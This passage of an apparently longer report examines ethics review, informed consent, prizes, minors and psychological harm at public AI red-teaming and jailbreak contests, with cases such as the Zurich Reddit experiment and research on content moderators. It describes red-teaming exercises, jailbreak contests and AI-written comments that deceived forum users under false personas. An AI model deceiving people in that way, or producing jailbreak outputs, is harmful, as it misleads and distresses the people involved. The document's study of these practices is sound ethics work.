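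The boards at the researchers' two universities, Georgia Tech and Princeton, treated the work as outside human-subjects research and did not flag it as unethical. Ben Zevenbergen, a graduate student from outside the team, persuaded the researchers to reduce the risk. According to *Bit by Bit*, they cut the list of target sites to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which browsers often contact in normal use. SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, published the paper in 2015 with a statement that its committee endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. *Bit by Bit* notes that SIGCOMM had never attached such a statement to a paper before.

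The boards may well have applied their definition correctly. *No Encore for Encore?* (Narayanan and Zevenbergen, 2015) also concluded that the project did not meet the standard definition of having human subjects, although Zevenbergen had criticized it. The main danger came from what visitors' computers did, and a board that looks only at the data researchers keep on individuals will miss that. Such a board would also miss the danger in a chemical weapons challenge, where the output may be harmful even if the participants' data is safe.

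The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits" are harder to excuse. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to show that an attacker could slip security flaws into open-source software by disguising them as small repairs. In 2020 they used false names to send a few such repairs to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers. They said they pointed out each flaw before anyone could adopt it. They consulted the university's ethics board only after other researchers complained, and the board ruled that the experiment was not research on humans.

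In April 2021 a senior Linux maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned contributions from the university after another member of the group sent patches that he believed were also deliberately flawed. Volunteers then rechecked hundreds of the university's earlier contributions. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a major security conference had accepted.

The researchers' defence was that they had studied the process for accepting repairs, not the maintainers. This relies on the "about whom" distinction, which looks weak here because the process consisted of people reading deceptive emails and answering them. A board could reasonably have called that interaction with human subjects. Even so, much of the damage, such as the wasted time, the lost trust and the possible risk to Linux users, would not have appeared in any data about individuals. The case also shows how much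 the decision about review depends on how researchers describe what they are studying.

At the University of Zurich, by contrast, a committee recognized the problem but could not enforce its advice. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and some comments used personal traits that another model had guessed from a user's posting history. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and its members had not consented to an experiment.

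A faculty ethics committee reviewed the plan in 2024. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the team later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

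The comparison with the Zurich experiment is only partial, because people at an elicitation event know that they are taking part. But designs also change at contests, such as when a sponsor adds a challenge a week before opening. Under the Common Rule, researchers must report such changes and wait for the board's approval, unless they are removing an immediate hazard. The Zurich experiment also made everyone on the forum less sure that they were arguing with a person, a harm that looking at members' records one by one would not reveal.

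### What recent papers report about their own approval

People who write about contests and red teaming handle ethics review inconsistently. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. They largely studied the players, including how many of the 217 active ones solved each task, how quickly, and how skill varied. Their ethics section doesn't mention a board. They relied on the event's terms of participation, removed identities before the analysis and reported only totals. A university team that gathered the same data for research would probably have needed to ask a board, which might well have granted an exemption because the tasks involved things like hidden codes and the priority of support tickets.

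Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) obtained approval from the University of Warwick's biomedical and scientific research ethics committee for the interviews in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. They interviewed three experienced players and organisers, who consented in writing. They also followed public discussions among players, but used these only for context and identified nobody. Because the competitive community is so small, they thought pseudonyms inadequate and removed details such as nationality and the length of a player's career. An organiser who tells a board that the data are anonymous should check whether someone could use a public leaderboard to identify participants.

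Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used no human participants in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They had an AI model make 22,500 attacks on five target models, one of which was a copy of the attacker, to see how the wording of the instructions changed the results. In their ethics statement, they list the lack of participants as a limitation, since simulations cannot replace research with people. But the researchers still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to check the outputs. A board that looked only for research subjects would have found none, although the researchers were exposed to much the same material as graders at a live event.

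None of those three papers reports that a board reviewed a live elicitation event. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming and field testing need infrastructure that meets the requirements for research on human subjects, and that organisers should have psychological safeguards in place before anyone enrols. Several of them worked at Humane Intelligence, which helped to run the DEF CON 31 event.

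### Whether review should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory review is that a board is independent, while organisers under pressure to go ahead will be tempted to underrate the risks. Under the Common Rule, a board has at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the decision. A board can also require changes, monitor the work and withdraw its approval. These safeguards benefit volunteers whether or not the organiser plans to write about them, which suggests that review should not depend on those plans, as it does under the present test.

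Opponents mainly complain that boards are slow and tend to know little about computer security. A full review can take weeks, and a model may change in the meantime. A board may invite outside experts, but they cannot vote, and a board that doesn't understand a challenge may not realise that it needs an expert.

The complaint that boards overlook outsiders is the most serious, because better staffing would not fix it. Under the Common Rule's approval criteria, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. A board could carefully review the consent form for a weapons challenge and properly decline to discuss what would happen if somebody used the AI's answer. Sponsors and journalists might then take the approval letter as proof that the event was safe.

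Requiring an ethics board to review every elicitation event would be a mistake, because many events are mild and a board is the wrong body to judge the most dangerous ones. But there is a good case for independent review of how participants and graders will be treated whenever an event involves distressing material or minors, whether or not anyone intends to publish. People who understand the risk to outsiders should review it separately.

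### Alternatives to a university board

An organiser without a board can use another institution's board or hire an independent one. HHS allows institutions to do either, and a company or volunteer group that the rule does not bind can choose to pay for the same service. Such a board has experience with consent, distress and vulnerable participants but lacks security expertise, and if it charges fees, it has some reason to please its clients.

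Conference committees do understand the technology. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that several networking conferences require board approval for research on users and also assess each paper's ethics themselves. But they rarely reject papers on those grounds, and researchers disagree about how well the system works. It works worst where a field has not agreed on its norms, as with Encore. Committees also review a paper only after the event has taken place, so they cannot stop a bad one.

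An independent ethics panel set up for the event is the most suitable alternative to an ethics board. It could include a security researcher, a mental health professional, someone from a community that the challenges target and a specialist in any dangerous subject they cover. The organiser should give the panel the full list of challenges before registration opens, along with the plans for grading, storage and publication. The panel can then weigh the risks to outsiders, which a board would leave out.

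The organiser picks such a panel's members and may pay them, and no law gives the panel any authority. The organiser can partly address these weaknesses by giving the panel written power to remove a challenge or stop the event, excluding anyone with a stake in the models or the prizes from the panel, and publishing its decisions with the results. The Zurich case shows the risk of a panel that can only advise. A panel also cannot replace a board where the Common Rule applies, so a university may need both.

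Ashby needs review by an ethics board. Its organisers decide to keep the demographic questions, because they want to know whether people from the groups under attack find failures that others miss. That makes the participants human subjects, and the university's policy requires review regardless of who funds the work. The board will judge how Ashby treats the people at the event. The organisers send it the whole plan, including the 20 minors and a proposed study of how often the graders agree, and suggest an outside security researcher to advise it. A separate panel, made up of the safety officer, a counsellor, a chemist and a member of a local anti-racism group, will judge the danger to everyone else and take over the officer's power to strike out challenges. If the organisers change a challenge after approval, they must go back to both the board and the panel.

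## Asking for consent when nobody can predict the output

The consent form will make up much of what Ashby's ethics board reads. The Belmont Report calls for information, understanding and free choice, and the Common Rule also gives people the right to stop at any time. These requirements developed around medical and psychological studies, where researchers usually know what they will do to participants. The organiser of an elicitation event can describe the room, the rules and the prizes in advance, but not the text that a model will produce.

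### What valid consent requires

The Common Rule's section on consent (Code of Federal Regulations, *45 CFR Subtitle A*, 2019) requires researchers to tell people the purpose of the study, how long it takes, what participants will do, any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts, the likely benefits, how far records will be kept confidential and whom to contact. If the risk is more than minimal, they must also say whether treatment or compensation is available for an injury. Researchers must begin with the information most likely to affect a person's decision to take part. They must also give people enough time to think and ask questions, which someone at the front of a queue for a laptop does not have.

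Each part of informed consent is difficult at an elicitation event. Organisers can't disclose an output that doesn't exist yet. Participants may misunderstand even a truthful warning, because someone who has only used a well-guarded chatbot may take "offensive content" to mean swearing. Prizes, teachers and employers can make it harder to refuse. Participants can leave at any time, but they will already have read whatever made them want to leave, and nobody can recall a transcript once it is public.

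The rule allows for some ignorance by requiring researchers, where appropriate, to say that a procedure may carry risks that are "currently unforeseeable". People can reasonably consent to uncertainty, as volunteers for a new drug do, if they know roughly how bad things could get and can withdraw. An organiser who writes only that "anything could happen" has not told them how bad things could get. When an organiser can say less beforehand, consent depends more on how easily people can stop.

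### The kidnapping story

At one of AI Village's trial events, the prompt "My kids are 3, 5, and 6" produced a kidnapping story. The prompt was not an attack and mentioned nothing unpleasant. AI Village's planners had worried about rare outputs like this from the beginning. According to an account of the trial event, such an output is a great finding for the event, even though it may hurt the person who gets it.

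He also writes that "It's Ok to get disturbing content when you're expecting it". Most warnings at these events are based on that idea, but a parent who had lost a child could have read every warning, picked the arithmetic challenge and still received the kidnapping story.

AI Village responded by avoiding common triggers in its challenges and having a therapist on call. It also dropped image models because it thought images had a much bigger psychological impact than text. At an earlier demonstration, someone had asked an image model for "good nurses" and accidentally got sexual pictures. People also have less chance to look away from an image than from a story, which they can stop reading after the first line.

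None of the roughly 2,200 people at DEF CON 31 asked for the therapist, and the author doubts that production text models still have the problem. He may be right that it is now rare, since he would never have put the model that produced the story into production. But people can be upset without asking for a therapist, and contest participants are trying to defeat the guardrails that make production models safer. The head of Gray Swan told Kahn that the public Arena offers only models with guardrails. Some of the company's private contests use models without them, and those contests admit only vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. It makes sense to divide consent the same way, because guardrails limit what a stranger might encounter by accident.

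AI Village's account of an unprompted horror story means organisers can now foresee this type of failure, even though nobody could have guessed the plot. The consent form should therefore warn people that a model may produce material from a category they have declined, and the organiser should test the models beforehand to find out how often that happens.

### Contest terms and consent forms

Most contests rely on terms that people accept by entering, as in Prompt Labs' *HackAPrompt 2023 Challenge Rules* (2023). The company opened the online contest in May 2023 and offered prizes for tricking models into producing text that their makers had not intended. Its only warning was a sentence in which competitors acknowledged that this might result in "unexpected and potentially offensive text". That may have been enough for many players, since much unintended text is harmless. But the warning left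 out what the text might be about, how bad it might get and what to do if it was upsetting.

The code of conduct made the task harder to understand. It barred competitors from submitting offensive or discriminatory prompts, and Prompt Labs reserved the right to remove, without notice, any submission containing hate speech or explicit material. Competitors could obey the first rule, since an inoffensive prompt can elicit an offensive answer. The removal rule was a bigger problem, because a competitor whose attack worked could not know whether the company would score the submission or delete it. Competitors also had to promise not to use materials that broke the terms of service of companies such as OpenAI, even though OpenAI's models were among those used in the contest. If participants run a legal risk by attacking a model, the organiser should tell them before they start.

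In mid-2025, the terms of Gray Swan's Arena were shorter. They set a minimum age and disclaimed all liability but included no warning about distressing material, although the same page explained that jailbreaks produce unsafe outputs.

| | HackAPrompt 2023 | Gray Swan Arena, mid-2025 | Research consent under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people agree | By entering | By entering | Usually by signing a form, after time to think and ask questions |
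| Warning | One sentence about offensive text | None about distress | All reasonably foreseeable risks and discomforts |
| If a participant is harmed | The company accepts no liability, even for its own negligence | The company accepts no liability for damages of any type | Researchers may not ask people to give up negligence claims |
| Stopping | No provision | No provision | At any time, without penalty |
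| Use of entries | The company plans to publish them all, including any personal details in the prompts | The company and its partners get an irrevocable licence for any purpose | Researchers who collect identifiable private data must say whether they might reuse it with the identifiers removed |

These companies may not have broken any law, because the Common Rule covers research and they were running contests. But contest terms mainly protect the company from the entrant, whereas a consent form is supposed to help the entrant decide whether to take part. An organiser needs contest terms for matters such as tax and cheating, but accepting them doesn't show that an entrant understood the risks.

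A consent form can also conflict with a platform's terms. HHS's *Exculpatory Language in Informed Consent Documents* (1996) repeats that researchers may not use spoken or written wording that even appears to release them, their sponsor or their institution from liability for negligence. A university could write a careful consent form and then send participants to a commercial platform that makes them accept a waiver like HackAPrompt's before logging in. The organiser should read the platform's terms first and get any such clause removed for the event.

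### What the instructions send people to find

A participant's exposure depends heavily on the instructions, which they may not see until they sit down. In a November 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 by software. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the harms they named, whether they defined those harms or gave examples, and what they prohibited.

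Three sets of instructions to participants show how much this matters for consent. Anthropic told crowdworkers to make an assistant "behave badly" and suggested a few topics, such as how to rob a bank, but encouraged them to make up their own. They could therefore avoid a painful subject, but they had little idea what output they might get. Meta asked for hate speech, personal attacks and profanity and defined each, so its workers had a better idea of what to expect but less choice of subject. It also told them to avoid clearly offensive wording in their own messages. HackAPrompt had a similar rule, but Meta's was much easier to follow because Meta had said plainly what it wanted from the model. The South Korean stereotype study asked participants to elicit insults about people like themselves.

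In simulated attacks, Feffer and colleagues found that changing the type of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. They concluded that the range of harms an exercise finds is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". People may respond differently from a model, so the figures don't apply directly to a public event, but the conclusion still does because an organiser who writes a task about self-harm has decided that someone will probably read about it.

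Organisers should not leave participants unsure about what they are looking for, even if defining the harm means that slightly fewer attacks succeed. In the researchers' study, attacks succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time when the instructions defined the harm, and 18.7 per cent when they did not. The definitions may not have caused this gap, because the instructions came from only five real exercises, which differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish their instructions with the results, or at least describe them. Participants and the ethics board should get the instructions earlier, before participants register.

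Instructions can also change after people have agreed to them. According to Kahn, the Arena's $300,000 competition released new attack scenarios every week, so nobody who joined at the start could have known everything they would be asked to do. Organisers who add scenarios during an event need to ask for consent again whenever one involves a new kind of content.

Organisers can make outputs easier to predict by using stand-ins for real risks, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did in its 2024 pilot. The instructions told participants that revealing the plot of a television programme stood in for revealing private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025). Recipes containing forbidden ingredients stood in for risks such as harmful bias. Organisers can describe tasks like these almost completely in advance. NIST still asked participants afterwards whether the models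 had produced harmful material outside the scenario, and every elicitation event should do the same.

The slides in NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, which prepared people for the same pilot, covered its aims, the tasks and some tactics, but not distress or how to withdraw. Participants may have learned about those elsewhere. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, all tests with users were to follow the usual protocols for human subjects and be approved before anyone enrolled. The omission hardly matters when the task is to elicit film spoilers, but distress and withdrawal would be the most important topics to cover in a hate speech challenge.

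### Prizes, pay and pressure

Prizes vary, from the $4,500 graphics processors at DEF CON 31 to OpenAI's $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. Many volunteers get nothing, while pay in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ranged from $38 for a brief session in the South Korean study to $2,000 for ten hours' work by security professionals.

A US federal rule on research with prisoners offers a useful test of when a reward is too large, although it doesn't apply to contests. The rule, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires a review board to check that the advantages of taking part are not so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. By this test, a large payment is acceptable if people can still weigh the risks properly.

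Prizes are more likely than wages to undermine consent. A prize usually goes to whoever gets the most or the worst outputs, so a participant who is already upset has a reason to write one more prompt. A prize may also give someone with a history of self-harm a reason to hide it from an organiser who screens for it. A flat fee creates less of this pressure, as long as people keep it when they leave early.

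Refusing to pay is also unfair. Participants do work that model owners would otherwise have to buy, and some draw on painful experience to do it. An unpaid event will also tend to attract people who can go a day without pay, which undermines the argument for inviting a varied public. It is also somewhat condescending to withhold money from adults because it might persuade them to take part. Cutting the prize doesn't make the risks more reasonable, and if they are already reasonable, it is hard to object to paying people to accept them.

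In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) point out that payment changes what consent means. Someone scrolling through social media can ignore a post with a warning, but a crowdworker who declines a task loses the income. A contestant who skips the challenge worth the most points also loses something, though less. The people with the best reason to skip a hate speech challenge are often those the speech targets, so making that challenge essential to winning penalizes them for protecting themselves.

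Career rewards can be as persuasive as cash. Kahn reports that the relaunched Arena offers training certificates and a route for top performers to work on real testing projects. The US pilot offered something similar. Kennedy and colleagues write that the testers for a later in-person event came from its 30 highest scorers. That event covered six categories of risk in office software, so consent to look for film spoilers could not count as consent to take part in it. A student hoping for a job in AI safety might find such an invitation harder to refuse than a few hundred dollars. Organisers can keep offering these opportunities while leaving a participant's refusals out of any record that a recruiter sees.

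Pressure can also come from whoever brought the participant. AI Village tested its contest with 30 Houston Community College students at the South by Southwest festival in 2023, and its partners raised money to take community college students to DEF CON. AI Village said the students enjoyed themselves, and the funding opened the event to people who could not have afforded it. Still, a student whose travel someone else has paid for, and whose teacher is in the room, may not feel able to stop. An employee whose manager has signed up the whole team may feel the same pressure. Organisers can reduce it by asking each person privately, offering another activity that looks just as respectable, and never telling the teacher or manager who chose what. Gray Swan barred its own staff from winning prizes, presumably to keep the contest fair, but staff can still feel obliged to turn up.

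### Participants under 18

DEF CON admits teenagers, and AI Village required early in the design process that its challenges suit them. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a contest that let players pick any task, including some about covert surveillance and the relative worth of different groups. Gray Swan required entrants to be at least 18. So did the US pilot, although its film spoiler task was suitable for almost anyone. HackAPrompt's terms set no minimum age.

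Teenagers might find failures that nobody else would, and including them respects hacking's long tradition of welcoming young people with no formal training. But consenting to unpredictable output requires participants to know their own limits and be willing to stop in front of other people, which many 16-year-olds would find hard. Research with minors normally requires a parent's permission and the minor's own agreement, known as assent. A parent can judge a list of topics beforehand, but won't be there when the model departs from it.

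An organiser who can check ages and contact parents therefore doesn't need a single age limit for the whole event. Younger participants can do tasks that use harmless stand-ins for harmful content, while adults do the rest. An online contest that only asks people to tick a box saying they are 18 can't enforce that division. It should either check ages properly and exclude minors, or use only challenges that would be acceptable for a teenager who lied about their age.

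### A procedure for asking

Organisers have few models to follow. *Locating Risk* (2025), an interview study of 23 people who design sensitive tasks for crowdworkers, reports that such work has no standard procedure for warnings or consent. Qian and colleagues later held design sessions with 15 such designers, 11 workers and three representatives of the platforms that connect them. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings and a real chance to act on them, while some designers feared that detail would discourage people from taking part. That fear is understandable, but consent is meant to protect people who would refuse if they knew more.

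Organisers should send the form and the instructions several days before the event, and ask for separate consent to each category of content. Qian and colleagues showed workers designs that offered no way to opt out, a single choice about all "sensitive" tasks, or filters for particular subjects. Filters suit these events best, since someone may be able to tolerate reading racist abuse but unable to read about suicide. Graders need the same choice, and organisers should assign them only to categories they have accepted.

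Each category needs examples that show how severe the outputs can be. The organiser can describe the mildest and worst outputs from its own trial runs without reproducing them, and say how often the worst occurred. Very detailed warnings have a drawback, because some research suggests that warnings can increase anxiety beforehand, particularly among people who have experienced trauma. A reasonable compromise is to give a short description and offer more detail to those who want it.

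Consent to data use should be separate from consent to take part. Model owners usually need the transcripts to repair the model, which is the purpose of the event, so organizers should state on the consent form that this sharing is a condition of taking part. Participants should be able to refuse publication of the transcripts without losing their place.

Each challenge should open with a reminder that shows the category, the worst likely output and a button back to the board. These reminders are useful because by then people have seen what the models are like and may want to change their minds, although they will click through some of the reminders without reading them.

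Participants must be able to leave without penalty, and a sentence on a form isn't enough to ensure that. They should keep their fee and the points they have already earned, and be able to switch to another challenge without explaining why. The organiser can't promise that people who leave early will win as much as those who stay, but it can award separate prizes for each category so that avoiding one doesn't ruin someone's chances in the others.

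### The consent form at Ashby

The Ashby organisers replace most of the $20,000 prize fund with a flat fee. All 300 participants will get $50 when they arrive for their three-hour shift, which uses $15,000, and the remaining $5,000 will pay for ten $500 prizes, divided among the challenges. Participants aged 16 or 17 may attempt only the private data challenge, with a parent's permission. The organisers had planned to exclude minors only from the self-harm challenge, but now exclude them from the hate speech challenge too, because they can't tell a parent how bad the worst output might be.

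The adult form, which the board will review, reads:

A consent form for a study of up to three hours, in which participants try to make three chatbots produce things they should not, could describe what each challenge might produce and let participants choose which to try, with the option to change their minds on the day. The private data challenge might produce invented names, addresses and medical records. Hate speech might range from insulting generalisations about a group to long passages with slurs and calls for violence, and self-harm content from advice to hide distress from friends to encouragement to hurt oneself. The form would also warn that some people find the work upsetting and that a chatbot may produce something disturbing on any subject, even unprompted. Participants could then close the conversation and, if they wished, tell the help desk, which would arrange free support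 then or later. They could decline to take part or stop at any time without giving a reason, and those who left early would keep the $50 paid on arrival and any points earned towards each challenge's prizes. Participants would have to agree to let the three companies receive their conversations, without their names, to repair the chatbots, and the form would ask them to leave out personal details. Publication would be optional, and they could change that choice for 30 days, but published copies could not be recalled. The form would explain that the companies allow these tests only at the event, and that people who repeat them at home could lose their accounts or get into legal trouble. It would direct questions about the study to the organisers and questions about participants' rights to the university's ethics board, and state that signing does not take away any legal right.

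The optional questions about age, ethnicity and experience will have their own page, which will explain why the researchers are asking. If the organisers add a replacement for the chemical weapons challenge, they will send everyone a new form, and having signed this one will not count as agreeing to the replacement.

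## What research on moderators and red teamers shows about psychological harm

Ashby's consent form warns that some people find the work upsetting, but it can't specify how many, how badly or for how long, because researchers know very little about people who attend elicitation events. Gillespie and colleagues point out that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of any kind of AI red teaming. They suggest learning from content moderators, who review social media posts and remove those that break the rules. Moderators are easier to study because tens of thousands of people do the job full time, but findings about full-time workers may not apply to people at a weekend contest.

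### Surveys and interviews with moderators

As of 2021, no scientific study had measured how many moderators develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, reviewed the literature and found mostly journalism and comparisons with other jobs. One reporter who had interviewed more than 100 moderators believed that a significant number had PTSD, but the reviewers warned that people with symptoms may be overrepresented in such interviews. They thought working conditions were also part of the problem, since many moderators have quotas and managers constantly measure their accuracy.

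Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, interviewed 11 people from eight countries whose work included viewing child sexual abuse material. Moderators described unwanted thoughts of the material, avoidance of children, anxiety and growing cynicism. Even those who said the job hadn't affected them gave examples of difficulties when the interviewers probed. The symptoms resembled secondary traumatic stress, which is trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. The study had only 11 volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show how common such symptoms are. Spence and colleagues also cite contrary results from a survey in which police officers who investigated online child exploitation reported higher wellbeing than adults in general, and from another study that found little secondary traumatic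 stress among volunteer moderators.

Spence also worked on *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, an anonymous online survey that measured distress with the ten-question CORE-10. About 35 per cent of the moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range. *When Testing AI Tests Us* gives 93.1 per cent for this survey, but Spence has since repeated the lower figure. An open survey may attract the people who are most upset, so Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the exercise inside one company. Of about 200 moderators there, 160 replied, and 24 per cent of them scored in that range.

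At that company, moderators who encountered distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point scale than those who encountered it weekly or monthly, who scored about the same as those who encountered it less often. This suggests that frequent exposure is worse, but the survey asked about content that moderators found distressing, and someone who is already struggling may find more content distressing. However, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

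Surveys have found the most distress among moderators in Africa. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 countries, and 55 per cent scored in the moderate-to-severe or severe range for psychological distress on the CORE-10. They were much more distressed than moderators in other regions. In follow-up interviews with 15 of them, moderators blamed poor pay, expired work permits and inadequate wellness programmes as well as the content.

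Former moderators in the African survey were more distressed than current ones, which Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret as evidence of lasting harm. Alternatively, the most distressed moderators may leave, or former moderators who have recovered may not answer surveys. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators, in case their employer was watching them closely. The sample therefore included only former Meta moderators, so it is hard to interpret the finding that 78 per cent of them had at least moderate-to-severe distress, compared with 47 per cent of TikTok moderators.

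The most reassuring results come from researchers who all work for the moderators' employer, TaskUs. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) studied 311 moderators at the company, a contractor that offered them resilience training during paid hours. Their average secondary traumatic stress was low, about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, and hardly changed over roughly a year. Burnout, resilience and job satisfaction worsened slightly. But everyone was offered the training, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Only 131 people provided data at the last stage, and Savio and colleagues could not tell whether the others had quit, declined to answer or started too recently. TaskUs also screens applicants psychologically before hiring them, whereas few public contests screen participants this way.

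These studies are hard to combine. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that researchers agree little on what to measure, and a general distress score from Kenya can't be compared directly with a secondary trauma score from the Philippines.

### Diagnoses and lawsuits

Questionnaires can greatly overstate how many people have a disorder. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave a PTSD questionnaire to 19 moderators in the Seattle area, and five scored high enough for a probable diagnosis. When trained interviewers assessed the same 19 people, only one met the criteria for current PTSD. In a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers, 15 per cent also scored that high, but the interviewers found no PTSD in the group. With only one case among 19 moderators, the true rate could be anywhere from almost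 zero to about 26 per cent.

The two groups still differed in the interviews. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 people in the other group, and 11 had a history of major depression, compared with seven. The researchers had not assessed anyone before they started moderating, so some of these problems may predate the work. In a separate sample of 166 moderators working for contractors abroad, 26 per cent passed the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD and nearly half passed one for depression. Gauthier and colleagues did not interview that group, and its PTSD figure may well be inflated in the same way.

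Clinicians diagnose PTSD in moderators. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a case from their psychiatric practice in Barcelona. A single case shows that the condition can occur, which matters to an organiser with a duty of care, but it doesn't help predict how many people will develop it.

Under the standard US diagnostic manual, exposure through a screen counts as a possible cause of PTSD only if it is part of someone's work. A paid grader might therefore qualify for a diagnosis that a contestant with identical symptoms could not get. The exposure must also be to details of a traumatic event, and a chatbot's invented story may not count as one. An organiser who promised to help only people with a diagnosis could exclude people who were badly affected.

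Lawsuits provide a different kind of evidence. Meta paid $52 million to settle a US case brought by Facebook moderators who had developed PTSD, as McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) recount in *No Evidence of Protection*. No court decided whether the work had made them ill. According to Spence and DeMarco, a Spanish court ruled that another moderator's mental health condition was work-related.

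In December 2024 the Guardian reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. A diagnosis is stronger evidence than a survey score, but these moderators were in a legal dispute with Meta and its contractors, and people who sue are likely to be among the worst affected. Abdelkadir and colleagues describe African moderators' legal action as still under way in 2026. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), Meta responded to the Kenyan lawsuits by moving its African moderation to Ghana, where conditions were even worse.

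In UNI Global Union's survey of 206 moderators, *The People Behind the Screens*, about 81 per cent said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. The 113 moderators and data labellers interviewed for Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) described harms including PTSD and substance dependency. Both organisations campaign for better conditions and neither set out to diagnose anyone, so their findings are more useful for understanding workers' complaints than for estimating risk.

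### Experiments on softening the exposure

Platforms let moderators blur images or turn them grey to make them less disturbing, but researchers disagree about whether this reduces harm. Savio and colleagues cite three studies in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without making moderators less efficient. McDonough and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, led by one of their own team, in which greyscale and blurring failed to reduce harm during simulated moderation. The later result is a good reason not to rely on these tools alone. Blurring can also make moderators less accurate even if they work just as quickly, because they may miss the detail that breaks a rule.

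McDonough and colleagues tested a technique that guides for journalists often recommend, imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass between yourself and the screen. They asked 202 people recruited online to judge 32 images, half of which clearly broke Facebook's rules (one example was a picture of a dead body). Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to imagine the glass and got three reminders. Afterwards everyone spent five minutes reading an unrelated article and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind.

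Imagining the glass made no detectable difference to the number or unpleasantness of intrusive thoughts, or to participants' anxiety and mood. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small-to-medium benefit but could have missed a smaller one. Five minutes is also too short to show any effect on nightmares a week later. Even so, the researchers concluded that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators.

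Well-meant measures can also backfire. In an earlier experiment, researchers showed moderators pictures of baby animals and other cheerful subjects during their breaks, and experienced moderators reported more stress. The researchers suspected compassion fatigue, the loss of sympathy that can follow long exposure to suffering. Organisers have reason to be wary of adopting a measure just because it sounds soothing.

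Research on greying and blurring images is of limited use for most elicitation events because they use text. Turning text grey doesn't protect the reader, and no one can judge a paragraph that is blurred.

### What is known about AI red teamers

*When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse and colleagues, makes the fullest case for treating red teaming as a separate hazard. It uses the term "interactional labor" for the work of posing as an attacker, drawing out harmful outputs and recording them. It divides this work into four activities and matches each to a profession it resembles.

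Like red teamers, actors pretend to be other people. Some who played seriously ill patients for medical trainees began to have the patients' symptoms in daily life, and others had nightmares about their characters' traumas. Therapists spend their days thinking about harm they can't stop, and can become emotionally exhausted. Conflict photographers witness suffering and then revisit it to document it. Some treat distressing material like radiation and track how much they have absorbed. Moderators are the fourth comparison because, like red teamers, they repeatedly review harmful content.

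Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy and collected no new data on red teamers, so their comparisons suggest what might go wrong without showing how often it does. Some of the comparisons are weak. They cite higher rates of PTSD symptoms among veterans who had killed people in war, and psychological problems among slaughterhouse workers. Those people have killed, while a red teamer has only made a computer produce harmful text. If guilt about causing harm is what injures people, that difference should matter a great deal. The imaginary bulletproof glass was one of the techniques they borrowed from journalism, which shows that a practice can be well established in another profession without working.

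There is better evidence that people can feel stress about harming someone who doesn't exist. Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment by having participants give electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered questions wrongly. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. The experiment is fairly similar to typing abuse into a chatbot, but it measured stress at the time, not lasting harm.

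Pendse and colleagues also draw on earlier interviews in which red teamers reported guilt, poor sleep, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. But when Anthropic measured the wellbeing of people who had red-teamed its models, they felt positive about their tasks. The two groups may have done quite different work, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

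Gillespie and colleagues say their essay doesn't rest on any particular empirical study. They are concerned with who does the work and on what terms. Employees have job security but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, contractors often have fewer protections, and volunteers get only what the organisers choose to provide.

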